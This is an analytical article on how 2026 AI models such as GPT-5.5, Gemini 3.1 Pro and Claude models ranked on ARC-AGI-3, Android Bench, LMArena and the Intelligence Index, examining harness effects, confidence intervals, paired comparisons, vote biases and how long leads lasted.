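In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) attributed Astra's jump from 62.7% to 99.9% to the harness. That is correct, but the title overstates the harness's role, because Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness is about 146 times GPT-5.5's 0.43% in the same harness. Poor memory between moves may explain some of GPT-5.5's low score. It is hard to say how much, because in the foundation's early experiments a harness built by outside researchers raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

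### Does a single score mean anything?

Noam Brown objected to single-number comparisons because a model's results depend on how much computation it uses, and his objection applies to all these tests. On the Intelligence Index, GPT-5.5 scored 57 at medium effort and 60 at xhigh, which cost nearly three times as much. A table that lists only the 60 leaves out the tradeoff between score and price that most customers face, and a comparison with a rival can change depending on which settings the tester picks.

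Britain's AI Security Institute found more support for this when it tested GPT-5.5's hacking skills before release. The model's results kept improving with more tokens, up to the institute's limits of 50 million per attempt on the smaller tasks and 100 million on simulated networks.

ARC-AGI-3 later provided the best evidence for Mowshowitz's reply that, on some problems, more spending won't help a model below a certain threshold of ability. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning turned off, so effort may hardly matter once a model is capable enough. But in the standard harness, the same model's scores ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at max, which fits Brown's view much better. The max run also cost less, at about $26,000 compared with $38,000 for the low-effort run.

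It is hard to tell a model that can't do a task from one that rarely succeeds. One of the British institute's tests was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take an expert 20 hours. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts and that GPT-5.4 had never completed it. GPT-5.5 may have gained an ability that GPT-5.4 lacked, or GPT-5.4 might have succeeded with more attempts, since a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

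Repeated attempts can help separate a model's consistency from its ability to solve more problems. Mowshowitz cited results from ZeroBench, a set of very hard questions about images, on which each model had five tries per question. GPT-5.5 answered 10% of the questions correctly on all five tries, up from 8% for GPT-5.4. It got 22% right at least once, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4. These differences are small, but on this test GPT-5.5 seems slightly more consistent without being able to solve more problems.

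## How did GPT-5.5 come top of Google's Android Bench?

GPT-5.5 also came first on Android Bench, Google's leaderboard of how well models solve programming problems from real Android projects. In May 2026 it solved 74.0% of the tasks on average, while GPT-5.4 and Google's own Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 72.4%. Google's published margins of error were about four times as large as this 1.6-point lead, but several headlines still emphasized that Google had ranked a rival's model above its own.

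### How the benchmark worked

Google started with 38,989 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. Google says it looked for accepted changes from the past three years that fixed a reported problem and came with tests. The project also needed at least 500 stars, a measure of popularity on the code-hosting site GitHub. Reviewers checked that the code compiled and that the description gave enough context, then an Android specialist decided whether the task was complex and relevant enough.

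This process left gaps, so Google wrote some missing tests and rewrote descriptions that didn't properly explain the intended change. According to Harbor, the testing framework that now hosts the tasks, 88 of the final 100 came from pull requests and experts wrote the other 12. The median change was 32 lines of code, and the longest was 435.

In the spring, Google ran every model in the same simple harness, mini-swe-agent. The model read a description of the problem, explored the project by typing commands, and wrote a patch (a set of edits to the code). A separate program then applied the patch and ran the tests, and the model got credit only if they passed. Google ran each model on all 100 tasks ten times and averaged the results, so GPT-5.5's 74.0% represents about 740 successes in 1,000 attempts.

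*Elevating AI-assisted Android development and improving LLMs with Android Bench*, Google's launch post, lists migrating to the latest version of Jetpack Compose, Google's newer toolkit for building screens, as one kind of task in the benchmark. In the older system, Views, a developer typically lays out a screen in one file and writes separate code to update each part. In Compose, the developer writes functions that describe how the screen should look for given data, and the toolkit redraws whatever has changed.

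As an invented example, suppose the description calls for converting an old settings screen to Compose. The model has to find the layout file and the code that saves the settings, write the new functions, connect the two, and add any missing library to the project. A test might then tap the notifications switch and check that the app has saved the change. If the model forgot to connect the switch, it would get no credit, even if the rest of the screen was good. But a screen with ugly spacing could pass, because the tests didn't check visual layout. Google acknowledged this limitation when it later introduced a harder version.

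Another problem is that a model may have been trained on the accepted fix, because the code is public. Google put a "canary string" in the task files, a distinctive piece of text that AI companies can search for to keep the benchmark out of their training data. Its staff also read records of the models' attempts and checked that successful patches were legitimate fixes.

These measures probably help only a little. The canary string works only if companies filter for it, and it doesn't remove the original pull requests from GitHub. A memorised fix can also look legitimate to someone reading the record. But memorisation could have raised every model's score, so it is a better reason to doubt the 74% than the ranking.

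### From Gemini to GPT-5.5

Gemini 3.1 Pro was first with 72.4% when the leaderboard opened on 5 March, according to Google's *Leaderboard Archive* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 was second with 66.6%. On 7 April Google added GPT-5.4, which tied with Gemini at 72.4%.

GPT-5.5 took first place on 5 May. 9to5Google's *Google just tested a bunch of new AI models* (2026) presented this as news from the 18 May update, but the top scores were the same in both versions. The later update added open-weight models and columns for time, tokens and cost.

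| Model, 18 May | Score (%) | Cost per run | Hours per run | Tokens per run (millions) | 95% interval |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0 | $133.9 | 15.5 | 64.5 | 66.8–80.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.4 | $91.7 | 21.2 | 64.2 | 65.4–79.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.4 | $49.0 | 11.5 | 75.4 | 65.1–78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.7 | $124.3 | 11.6 | 90.0 | 60.5–75.9 |

Google kept the leading models' old scores when it added new ones. The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 AI Model Secures the Top Position on Android Bench Leaderboard* (2026) gives the test dates as 27 February for Gemini, 16 March for GPT-5.4 and 27 April for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7, which Google also tested on 27 April, came fourth.

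### What the intervals mean

A different set of 100 Android tasks would have produced different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats benchmark questions as a sample from a much larger, unseen population. On this view, 74.0% estimates the score GPT-5.5 would get on all tasks of this kind. If Google repeatedly drew 100 tasks at random and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain that score.

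GPT-5.5's interval extends about 6.9 points either side of its midpoint. Dividing by 1.96 gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, which is the typical error from having only this sample. The choice of tasks seems to contribute much more to this error than variation between runs. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which describes a newer 100-task coding benchmark, found that rerunning the models barely changed their scores and that most of the uncertainty came from which tasks were in the set.

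However, Google's tasks weren't a random sample, and the intervals don't account for that. Libraries, packages of code that other programs use, supplied 58% of the tasks, although 63% of the Android projects on GitHub were apps.

The intervals also changed slightly between versions. Gemini's upper limit fell from 79.8 in March to 79.3 in April and 78.8 in May, while its score stayed at 72.4. Google probably recalculated the intervals by resampling the tasks at random, which gives slightly different results each time. The total change of one point is harmless, but it is more than half of GPT-5.5's lead.

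### Why overlapping intervals don't settle it

It is tempting to conclude that two models have tied because their intervals overlap, but this is a mistake even when the two scores are independent. The standard error of the difference between scores A and B is then

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²).

With an error of 3.5 points for each model, the combined error is about 4.9. A lead of about 9.7 points would be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, even though the two intervals would overlap until the lead reached about 13.7. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) points out that the combined error is never larger than the sum of the two separate errors, so intervals that don't overlap do indicate a significant difference.

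GPT-5.5 and Gemini also attempted the same tasks, so their scores weren't independent. If Google happened to choose easy tasks, both models would benefit and the difference between them might hardly change. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a paired comparison for this reason, which subtracts a term for how closely the two scores move together:

SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2Cov(A, B).

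The covariance, Cov, is large when both models fail the same tasks. If the correlation between the models' scores on individual tasks were 0.8, the standard error of the difference would fall from 4.9 points to about 2.2.

The leaderboard averages don't show that correlation. Suppose GPT-5.5 passed one more run in ten than Gemini on 16 tasks, and the two tied on the other 84. GPT-5.5 would lead by 1.6 points with a standard error of only 0.4, which would be convincing. If it instead passed four more runs in ten on 22 tasks, four fewer on 18, and tied on the rest, the lead would still be 1.6 points, but the standard error would be 2.5, so Gemini could easily do better on a new set of tasks.

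A task-by-task comparison would also show developers which tasks account for the difference. If the two models have different strengths, a team that mostly works on cameras or Compose screens could choose whichever does better on those. The project's code page, Android Bench, has instructions for downloading the patches and records behind the leaderboard scores, so outsiders can make this comparison.

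### Luck between runs

Even a task-by-task comparison would probably not establish that GPT-5.5 was better, because a model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Google's intervals allow a rough estimate of how much this variation matters, assuming Google calculated them by treating the tasks as a sample, as Miller describes.

The variance of a single attempt is *p*(1 − *p*), which for GPT-5.5 is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.192. Call the part that comes from some tasks being harder than others *b*, and the part that comes from luck on the same task *w*. Averaging ten runs divides *w* by ten, so with 100 tasks

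(*b* + *w*/10) / 100 ≈ 0.035².

Since *b* + *w* = 0.192, *w* must be about 0.08. Random variation between runs therefore gives GPT-5.5's score a standard error of √(0.08/1,000), or about 0.9 points. Gemini's standard error is similar, so the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.3 points from this source alone, even if exactly the same tasks are hard for both models. GPT-5.5's lead is about 1.2 times that, well below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

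Other research suggests this estimate is reasonable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, and found that a model's score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run was counted. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation from that experiment that reliably detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs, and a one-point gain about 36. Android Bench has a fifth as many tasks as SWE-bench Verified. If models' results varied as much on each of its tasks, detecting a gain of 1.6 points would take about 70 runs of each model, and Google did ten.

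So GPT-5.5 and Gemini were effectively tied. The result makes GPT-5.5 somewhat more likely to be the better model for tasks like these, but not by enough to justify choosing it. GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.7 by 5.3 points, and a paired comparison could well confirm that lead. This would require a correlation of roughly 0.75 or more between the two models' task scores, which seems plausible when the same tasks are hard for every model.

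### What first place cost

A full run with GPT-5.5 cost 46% more than with GPT-5.4 and 2.7 times as much as with Gemini. Each solved task cost $1.81 with GPT-5.5, $1.27 with GPT-5.4 and $0.68 with Gemini. GPT-5.5 cost about $85 more per run than Gemini and solved 1.6 more tasks, which is $53 for each extra solution. That might still be cheaper than an engineer's time, if the extra solutions were real.

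A second attempt with Gemini may be a better use of the money. By the same rough estimate of luck between runs, retrying the tasks that Gemini failed would bring its total to about 81%, and even two full runs would cost only $98. This works only when there are good tests to identify the failures, as there are in Android Bench but not in many real projects.

GPT-5.5's run cost less than twice as much as GPT-5.4's, even though OpenAI had doubled its rates and the two models used almost the same number of tokens. GPT-5.5's run averaged about $2.08 per million tokens, less than half the standard input price, probably because of caching. An agent sends the record of its work back to the model at every step, and companies usually charge less for text that the model has recently processed. GPT-5.5 may have benefited more from this discount than GPT-5.4 did, or written fewer output tokens, which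 are more expensive.

GPT-5.5 was also faster than its predecessor. It averaged about nine minutes per task, compared with 13 for GPT-5.4 and seven for Gemini. These times include network delays, and Google measured them on different dates, so the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini may not mean much. Google also warned that a model can look cheap and fast because it fails early, but that hardly matters here because the three models had such similar scores.

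A bigger gap in the data is that Google's spring tables don't list reasoning effort. Developers who use a different setting from Google's could get a noticeably different score and bill, as on the Intelligence Index.

### Ranking a rival first

eWeek's *Gemini Beats Claude, GPT in Google's First Android AI Coding Benchmark* (2026) introduced Gemini's March lead with "Not surprisingly". By May, the headline of daily.dev's *Google ranks the best AI for building Android apps* ended with "the winner isn't Gemini".

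The change does count in Google's favour. Google tested GPT-5.5 four days after its release and put it in first place eight days later, though it could have delayed the update or left the model out. In June it placed its own new Gemini 3.5 Flash sixth, with 63.7%. 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash lands on Google’s Android coding rankings* noted that Flash cost about three times as much per run as Gemini 3.1 Pro, though Google had promoted it as cheaper and faster. Google also published the tasks and the harness, so a competitor that suspected cheating could repeat the tests.

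Neither Gemini's lead in March nor GPT-5.5's first place shows whether the benchmark is fair. The choice of tasks could favour Gemini by several points and still leave it second. Google gave priority to what it called its "opinionated" standards for Android apps, which include Compose and other libraries that it develops. Many developers use these libraries, so the choice is sensible for a test of Android programming, but a team whose app relies on other libraries might see a different ranking.

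Google also has a commercial reason to welcome good models from other companies, because they help people make apps for Android, so ranking OpenAI first was less of a sacrifice than the headlines implied. Gemini had also practically tied with GPT-5.5 for little more than a third of the cost, which "the winner isn't Gemini" leaves out.

Using one harness for every model didn't guarantee fairness either. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 254 SWE-bench leaderboard entries and found that the same model's score could differ by up to 29.8 points between harnesses, while only 8.8 points separated the top 30 entries. Developers who use GPT-5.5 in Codex, or Gemini in Google's own tools, may therefore get very different results from those produced with mini-swe-agent. In July, Google moved to a newer version of that harness and reran the models (Lopez-Latorre,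 2026, *Evolving how LLMs are measured for Android*). GPT-5.5's score rose by 6.2 points, nearly four times its lead in May.

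## Did GPT-5.5 lead LMArena by one point?

GPT-5.5 probably did not lead LMArena's own leaderboard. The reported lead matches a June table from a third party, OpenLM.ai, that put GPT-5.5 one point above Claude Opus 4.7. Arena, as LMArena now calls itself, ranked GPT-5.5 seventh for text when it added the model in April, and in mid-May it still placed three other companies ahead of OpenAI. Even with a one-point lead, GPT-5.5 would be expected to win only about 501 of 1,000 votes, compared with 500 for a tie.

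### How votes become ratings

According to Arena's *How It Works*, voters in its blind contests choose the better of two answers before learning which models wrote them. The 2024 paper *Chatbot Arena* describes these contests as anonymous and randomized, so voters can't pick an easy opponent for a favourite model.

Counting each model's wins would not be enough, because a model that happened to face weak opponents would look too good. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons, which Arena likens to Elo ratings. Each AI model gets a single rating. If model A's rating is *d* points higher than model B's, then

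A's expected share of the votes = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 50 points predicts about 57% of the votes, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. Adding 100 points to every rating would not change these predictions, so a score such as 1506 is meaningful only when compared with another score.

A computer then searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Suppose three models play each other 100 times each. A beats B by 60 votes to 40, and B beats C by the same margin, but A beats C by only 55 to 45. The first two results each suggest a gap of about 70 points, which would put A about 141 points above C, but the third suggests a gap of only 35. No set of ratings fits all three results, and the best fit puts A 35 points above B and B 35 points above C.

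With these ratings, A should get 55% of the votes against B, but it got 60%. A rating summarises a model's results against every opponent, so the prediction it gives for a particular pair can be wrong. GPT-5.5 could have a higher rating than Opus 4.7 and still lose most of their direct contests.

Arena used ordinary Elo ratings until December 2023. Chess federations update Elo ratings as new results come in, so recent games count for more. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that such a score adapts when the contests change but never settles. A score fitted to all the votes together settles on the true value if there is one. Chess players improve and decline, but a fixed version of a language model should stay the same, so fitting all the votes together suits Arena better.

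The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports, however, that Bradley-Terry was accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons, and could otherwise make a newcomer look stronger than it was. The researchers compared several ranking systems by how well each predicted results it hadn't seen, and found that Glicko, a system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results. Arena has since added a reweighting step to treat models with fewer contests fairly, according to LMArena's *Arena-Rank*. If the problem affected GPT-5.5 in its first week, it probably made the model's rank too high.

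### What one point is worth

The number of votes needed to confirm a lead rises very quickly as the lead shrinks. The last column below gives the number of votes at which a lead of that size would just reach the usual 95% threshold, if every vote compared the same two models.

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes | Direct votes needed |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 1 | 50.14% | about 460,000 |
| 10 | 51.4% | about 4,600 |
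| 50 | 57.1% | about 190 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 50 |

For a one-point lead, the share is only 0.144 percentage points above 50%. The margin of error on a share close to half is 1.96 × 0.5/√*n*, where *n* is the number of votes. Setting this equal to 0.00144 gives *n* = (0.98/0.00144)², or about 460,000. Even with that many votes, a real one-point lead would go undetected half the time, because the measured share would fall below the threshold as often as above it. Detecting the lead four times out of five would take about 950,000 votes.

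Arena had collected over 3.5 million votes across all its models by early April, according to MUFG's *AI Weekly 4 10 Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026), a newsletter from a Japanese bank. Testing one pair of models to this standard would have required more than a quarter of those votes.

Arena ranks models using both direct and indirect comparisons. If voters have compared GPT-5.5 with Gemini and Opus 4.7 with Gemini, those votes also help to estimate how GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 rank against each other. But each result against Gemini has its own error, so the indirect comparison is less precise than a direct one with the same number of votes.

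Arena's published intervals often extend 4 to 7 points either side of the rating. Suppose two models are one point apart and each has an interval of plus or minus 5 points. If their errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 3.6 points, more than three times the lead. With no other information, there is only about a 61% chance that voters really prefer the higher-rated model.

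Arena shows this uncertainty by giving each model a rank spread alongside its plain rank. The plain rank orders models by rating, with no ties. The spread gives the best and worst positions a model could have, given all the models' intervals. For instance, three models rated 1506, 1505 and 1500, each with an interval of 5 points either way, would rank first, second and third, but each would have a spread of first to third. Copies of the leaderboard on other websites often leave out both the intervals and the spread, which makes a one-point lead look like a real difference.

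### Where Arena ranked GPT-5.5

Two weeks before GPT-5.5's release, Claude Opus 4.6 held the first two places on Arena's text leaderboard, with and without its thinking mode. GPT-5.4 High was sixth on MUFG's list for 8 April, behind two Gemini models and a version of xAI's Grok.

Arena added GPT-5.5 at high effort to its boards for text, code, search, documents, images and expert questions on 27 April, under the name gpt-5.5-high, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reported that the model ranked seventh in text and ninth in web development that day. Claude Opus models held the top spots for text, images, documents, search and code, and GPT-5.5 missed the top five on most of these boards.

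Shumer and Forward Future both preferred Opus for frontend work, which fits the web development result because people voting on a web page mostly see its frontend.

Another article, *GPT-5.5 is out* (2026), also cites Arena's board of 27 April but puts GPT-5.5 fourth in text, with 1488 points, and fifth in code, with 1500. This article may be counting only each company's best model. Three or four versions of Claude Opus could easily rank above GPT-5.5, in which case counting this way would move GPT-5.5 from seventh to about fourth.

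Arena ranked companies this way in a 12 May post on X, which traeai's *The top 5 labs in Text Arena rankings by category* reproduces. Anthropic was first with Opus 4.7, Google second with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta third with Muse Spark, and OpenAI fourth with GPT-5.5 High. This is the clearest evidence from Arena itself about GPT-5.5's place in May. At least three models were ahead of GPT-5.5, so it wasn't in the lead.

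A third-party copy from the middle of the month ranked GPT-5.5 lower. LM Market Cap, a site that collects scores from several leaderboards, had Claude Opus 4.6 first with 1503 points, Opus 4.7 fourth with 1491 and GPT-5.5 tenth with 1475. GPT-5.4 scored ten points higher than GPT-5.5. By the rating formula, the 28-point gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 means voters would prefer Opus 4.6 about 54% of the time.

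The copy is poor evidence for GPT-5.5's exact rank because it doesn't give the model's effort setting and omits Muse Spark, which Arena had just placed third among the companies' models. But like Arena, it shows Claude first and GPT-5.5 some way behind.

### The votes Arena added in May

On 12 May, the same day as its post about the five companies, Arena began counting votes from an experiment it had started in March towards its leaderboards. Many visitors chat with a model they have chosen by name, and Arena had never counted votes from those conversations because the model wasn't anonymous. The experiment turned 10% of these sessions into contests between two randomly selected models. Arena said it would add the earlier votes from these contests, back to March, over the following month.

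Arena expected the extra votes to narrow its intervals and make the ranks settle faster. The extra votes also changed the mix of prompts, because contests in the middle of a conversation involve longer and harder requests, with more coding and more detailed instructions, than contests at the start of one.

Arena found two new biases in these votes. People favoured the answer on the left, which Arena calls Model A, and answers from the same company's models as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. For example, if someone has been chatting with Claude and the next two answers come from another Claude model and GPT-5.5, the Claude answer has an advantage that it wouldn't have with a fresh prompt. It may fit the tone of the conversation better, or the person may have chosen Claude because they like how it writes.

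The bias towards the model on the left would have little effect on the rankings if every model appeared on each side equally often. The company bias is more serious because it favours the companies whose models people most often choose to chat with, and collecting more votes doesn't remove it.

Arena corrected for both by adding a term for each to the Bradley-Terry calculation. In simplified form, the prediction for a contest depends on

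rating of A − rating of B + left-side advantage + same-company advantage,

where the last term helps whichever model has the advantage and is zero if neither or both do. The computer estimates the size of each advantage from the votes at the same time as it estimates the ratings. If models from the same company win 53% of contests that should be even, for example, the calculation credits the extra three percentage points to the conversation instead of the model. Arena applied the correction to text, images, search and documents.

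This correction is sensible, but it assumes the advantage is about the same for everyone. If Claude's users were more loyal than ChatGPT's, correcting by the average would leave Claude's ratings slightly too high and OpenAI's slightly too low. An error of one or two points would be hard to detect.

The change also makes it hard to compare scores from before and after. Arena warned that scores might shift slightly while it added the old votes, which was due to take until about mid-June. A model could gain or lose a point during that time even if voters' opinions of it stayed the same.

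### Where the one-point lead came from

The one-point lead appears in Chatbot Arena +, a table published by OpenLM.ai, which is separate from Arena. *AI Benchmark Report* (2026), published by the site AI Updates and dated 16 June, reproduces the table. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is first with 1510 points, GPT-5.5-high is second with 1506, and Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro are next with 1505 each. A copy AI Updates published a day earlier has the same scores for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

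In June, GPT-5.5 was second in OpenLM.ai's table, behind Fable 5 and one point ahead of Opus 4.7. Arena had added Fable 5 to its own boards only on 10 June. If OpenLM.ai's other scores were the same in May, GPT-5.5 would have led that table by one point. This is probably why people said it led LMArena, although its May position is inferred from June copies of the table.

Two features of the table suggest that it wasn't a faithful copy of Arena's leaderboard. Opus 4.6 isn't in the table's top five, although the model's thinking version was first on Arena in early April and still second in late July, according to MUFG's *AI Weekly 7 24 Global AI LM Rankings* (2026). The ratings are also unusually close together, with only six points between first place and fifth.

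OpenLM.ai's own page, *Chatbot Arena +*, states that the site computes its ratings from more than four million Arena votes. If OpenLM.ai ran its own calculation, perhaps on older votes or without Arena's adjustments, it could get a different order without making a mistake. But another column of the table is hard to reconcile with its stated source. It gives GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 76 points each on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while Artificial Analysis itself gave them 60, 57 and 57. The table's scores for the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles do match the published ones.

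AI Updates does not copy scores reliably either. On 19 June, its *AI Benchmark Update* (2026) printed a quite different table, also credited to OpenLM.ai, with Google's older Gemini 3 Pro first at 1501 points. It called this the highest Arena score ever recorded, although AI Updates had printed 1510 for Fable 5 three days earlier. The next day, AI Updates again listed Fable 5 first with 1510.

The main accounts of GPT-5.5's place in text compare as follows:

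| Account | Date | First place | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* | 27 April | A Claude Opus model | 7th |
| *GPT-5.5 is out* | 27 April | Not given | 4th (1488) |
| Arena's post, from traeai | 12 May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4th among companies |
| LM Market Cap | Mid-May | Claude Opus 4.6 (1503) | 10th (1475) |
| OpenLM.ai's table, from AI Updates | 16 June | Claude Fable 5 (1510) | 2nd (1506) |

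Only the last of these shows GPT-5.5 ahead of Opus 4.7. It is a copy of a third party's table, and it conflicts with what Arena posted in May. Even if the table was right, a one-point lead is well within the margin of error, so it gives almost no basis for choosing between the two models.

### Why voters and automated tests disagreed

GPT-5.5 led the Intelligence Index in the same week that Arena's voters ranked it seventh. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* suggested that benchmarks measure what models can accomplish, while votes measure "what they're like to work with". The second claim seems to overstate what votes measure, because an Arena vote is closer to a first impression. Most reviewers who used GPT-5.5 in Codex for days or weeks liked working with it.

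Ordinary prompts probably explain a good part of the difference. Many of the Intelligence Index's tests are hard enough to separate the leading models, while people ask Arena whatever they like, including many questions that every leading model answers well. If a tenth of prompts were hard, and a new model won 60% of votes on those and 50% on the rest, it would win 51% overall. That would give it a lead of 7 points, compared with 70 on the hard prompts alone.

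Arena's breakdown by category supports this explanation. In its post of 12 May, Arena described GPT-5.5 High as especially strong in mathematics and in its Expert category. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.5 overall but behind it on expert questions. Shumer's complaint that he often couldn't feel the improvement on routine work is consistent with this pattern.

When two answers are both correct, voters have to choose on other grounds, most obviously style. A longer answer with headings and bullet points can look more thorough than a short paragraph with the same content. Arena adjusts for this with "style control", which works like the correction for direct chats and adds terms for features such as length and formatting to the calculation. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the calculation attributes some of their success to length rather than to the model.

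Style control can adjust for word counts and headings, but it can't remove the whole effect of pleasant writing, because warmth, humour and a well-judged opening sentence are much harder to measure. GPT-5.5 could lose votes for its sometimes bland prose and its literal reading of requests, especially on the short, vague prompts people type when they are just trying out the site. Prompts in automated tests mostly spell out the task, so Opus has fewer chances to benefit from guessing what the person meant.

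The effort setting can't explain much of GPT-5.5's fall from first place to seventh. Artificial Analysis got its headline score with the model at xhigh, while Arena's voters saw it at high, but GPT-5.5 scored only one point lower on the Intelligence Index at high, according to AI Updates' report of 16 June. The setting could matter more in programming. On 14 May Arena added a separate entry to its code board for GPT-5.5 at xhigh in Codex's harness, which is closer to the product that reviewers had praised.

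Readers could also confuse GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.5 Instant, a separate model that OpenAI had put into ChatGPT and that Arena added in early May. According to traeai's *GPT-5.5 Instant by @OpenAI is in ChatGPT and has landed on Arena*, Instant ranked fifth for multi-turn conversations and eleventh for images. A table entry labeled only "GPT-5.5" could refer to either model, or to the same model at a different effort setting.

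Voters also can't check many of the answers they judge. Someone who asks about a drug interaction or a point of tax law usually doesn't know the answer. They may well prefer a confident reply to a hedged one, even when the confident reply is wrong. Mistaken AI-assisted advice similarly impressed graders in the consulting experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues.

The difficulty of checking answers probably helped GPT-5.5 on Arena, if it had any effect. AA-Omniscience penalised the model for guessing, which most voters can't do. This difficulty is a good reason to doubt that a high Arena rank shows accuracy, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 did worse with voters than on benchmarks.

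### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

The best-known criticism of Arena is about how companies use it. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the site, but voters saw a different version from the one Meta released. Arena said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also said it was changing its policies to prevent such confusion. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in a podcast interview, which Willison quoted, that the released version "has no tuning for that at all, so it's further down".

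A few weeks after the Maverick episode, Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the problem went well beyond one model. They found that a few large companies could test many private versions on Arena before a release and then publish only the best. Meta had tested 27 before Llama 4. Several of the researchers had an interest in the outcome because they worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, but others came from universities.

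Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions raises a score even if the versions are equally good. If a company submits 27 identical models, each with a confidence interval of ±5 points, the highest will score about 5 points above its true rating on average, by luck alone. This advantage should fade if Arena collects new votes after the release. The company may also find a version whose style voters prefer, and that advantage will last, although it may have little to do with the model's capability.

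Singh and colleagues also objected to how Arena distributed its data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. In their experiments, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on a test built from similar prompts. They also counted 205 models that Arena had quietly stopped showing to voters, compared with 47 on its official list of removed models. Removing models can distort a Bradley-Terry ranking because the calculation uses shared opponents to compare models that were never matched against each other.

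Arena has defended its testing by saying that around 70% of each month's prompts are new, so no company can predict what people will ask, however many versions of a model it tries. This is a good answer to the worry that models memorise the questions, but it doesn't address the main complaint. A company can still learn what style of answer people like, such as one that opens with a compliment and uses plenty of headings, and its model can use that style on any topic.

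Arena has since made changes that address some of the criticism. It has published the code that calculates its rankings, so outsiders can repeat the calculation on the votes it releases. Its changelog records new models and changes of method, and directs readers to a public list of retired models, which should make it much harder to drop a model unnoticed. People who look at Arena's own page also see the rank spread, which discourages them from reading too much into a small lead.

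Private testing is harder for outsiders to check. The changelog lists the models that join the public boards but not the versions a company tried beforehand, so readers can't tell from it how many versions of GPT-5.5 OpenAI tested privately, if any. Arena also still shares some of its users' feedback with developers. If OpenAI did tune the model for Arena's voters, its seventh place suggests that the tuning had limited success.

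## How long did GPT-5.5's leads last?

GPT-5.5 led the Intelligence Index for 35 days and Android Bench for about nine weeks. A Claude model replaced it each time.

| Ranking | First from | Overtaken on | Days | Overtaken by | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | ---: | --- | ---: |
| Intelligence Index | 23 April | 28 May | 35 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.2 points |
| GDPval-AA (office work) | 23 April | 28 May | 35 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 121 Elo points |
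| Android Bench | 5 May | 8 July | 64 | Claude Fable 5 | 4.3 points |

The table leaves out Arena's text ranking, because GPT-5.5 probably never led it, even by the one point that people reported.

### Opus 4.8, then Fable 5

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 61.4 on the day of its release, 1.2 points above GPT-5.5. This lead was smaller than GPT-5.5's lead in April, and it is weak evidence that Opus 4.8 was the better model overall. GPT-5.5 was still ahead on CritPt, a test of research-level physics. Opus 4.8 had a clearer lead on office work, where it was 121 Elo points ahead, which implies that it would win about 67% of direct comparisons. It took about 30% more turns than GPT-5.5 to do this work.

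Opus 4.8 held first place for 12 days. On 9 June Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5 at 64.9, nearly five points above GPT-5.5. Fable 5 had the best result on five of the index's ten tests, whereas GPT-5.5 had led outright on two. Fable 5 also beat GPT-5.5's record for the most correct answers on AA-Omniscience, the test of factual knowledge. For safety reasons, Anthropic passes some sensitive requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of the index's tasks, so a small part of Fable 5's score comes from Opus 4.8's answers.

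GPT-5.5 was still a reasonable purchase in mid-June. Fable 5 was unavailable, and Artificial Analysis scored Opus 4.8 at 56 and GPT-5.5 at 55. GPT-5.5 was also cheaper and faster, with an average task costing $0.99 and taking 3.7 minutes, compared with $1.78 and 6.4 minutes for Opus 4.8.

### Why 60 in April can't be compared with 58 in October

GPT-5.5's score fell from 60 to 55 in June because Artificial Analysis changed its tests. Fable 5 dropped from 64.9 to 60 in the same revision. The firm introduced harder tests of command-line work and customer service, gave more weight to tasks that take many steps, and removed an instruction-following test that no longer separated the best models.

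Artificial Analysis made larger changes in version 5, which it released on 27 October with Claude Opus 5.5 in the lead at 58. That score isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 60 in April, because none of April's ten tests was still in the index in its original form. Artificial Analysis had dropped six, including GDPval-AA, and replaced the other four with revised or newer versions.

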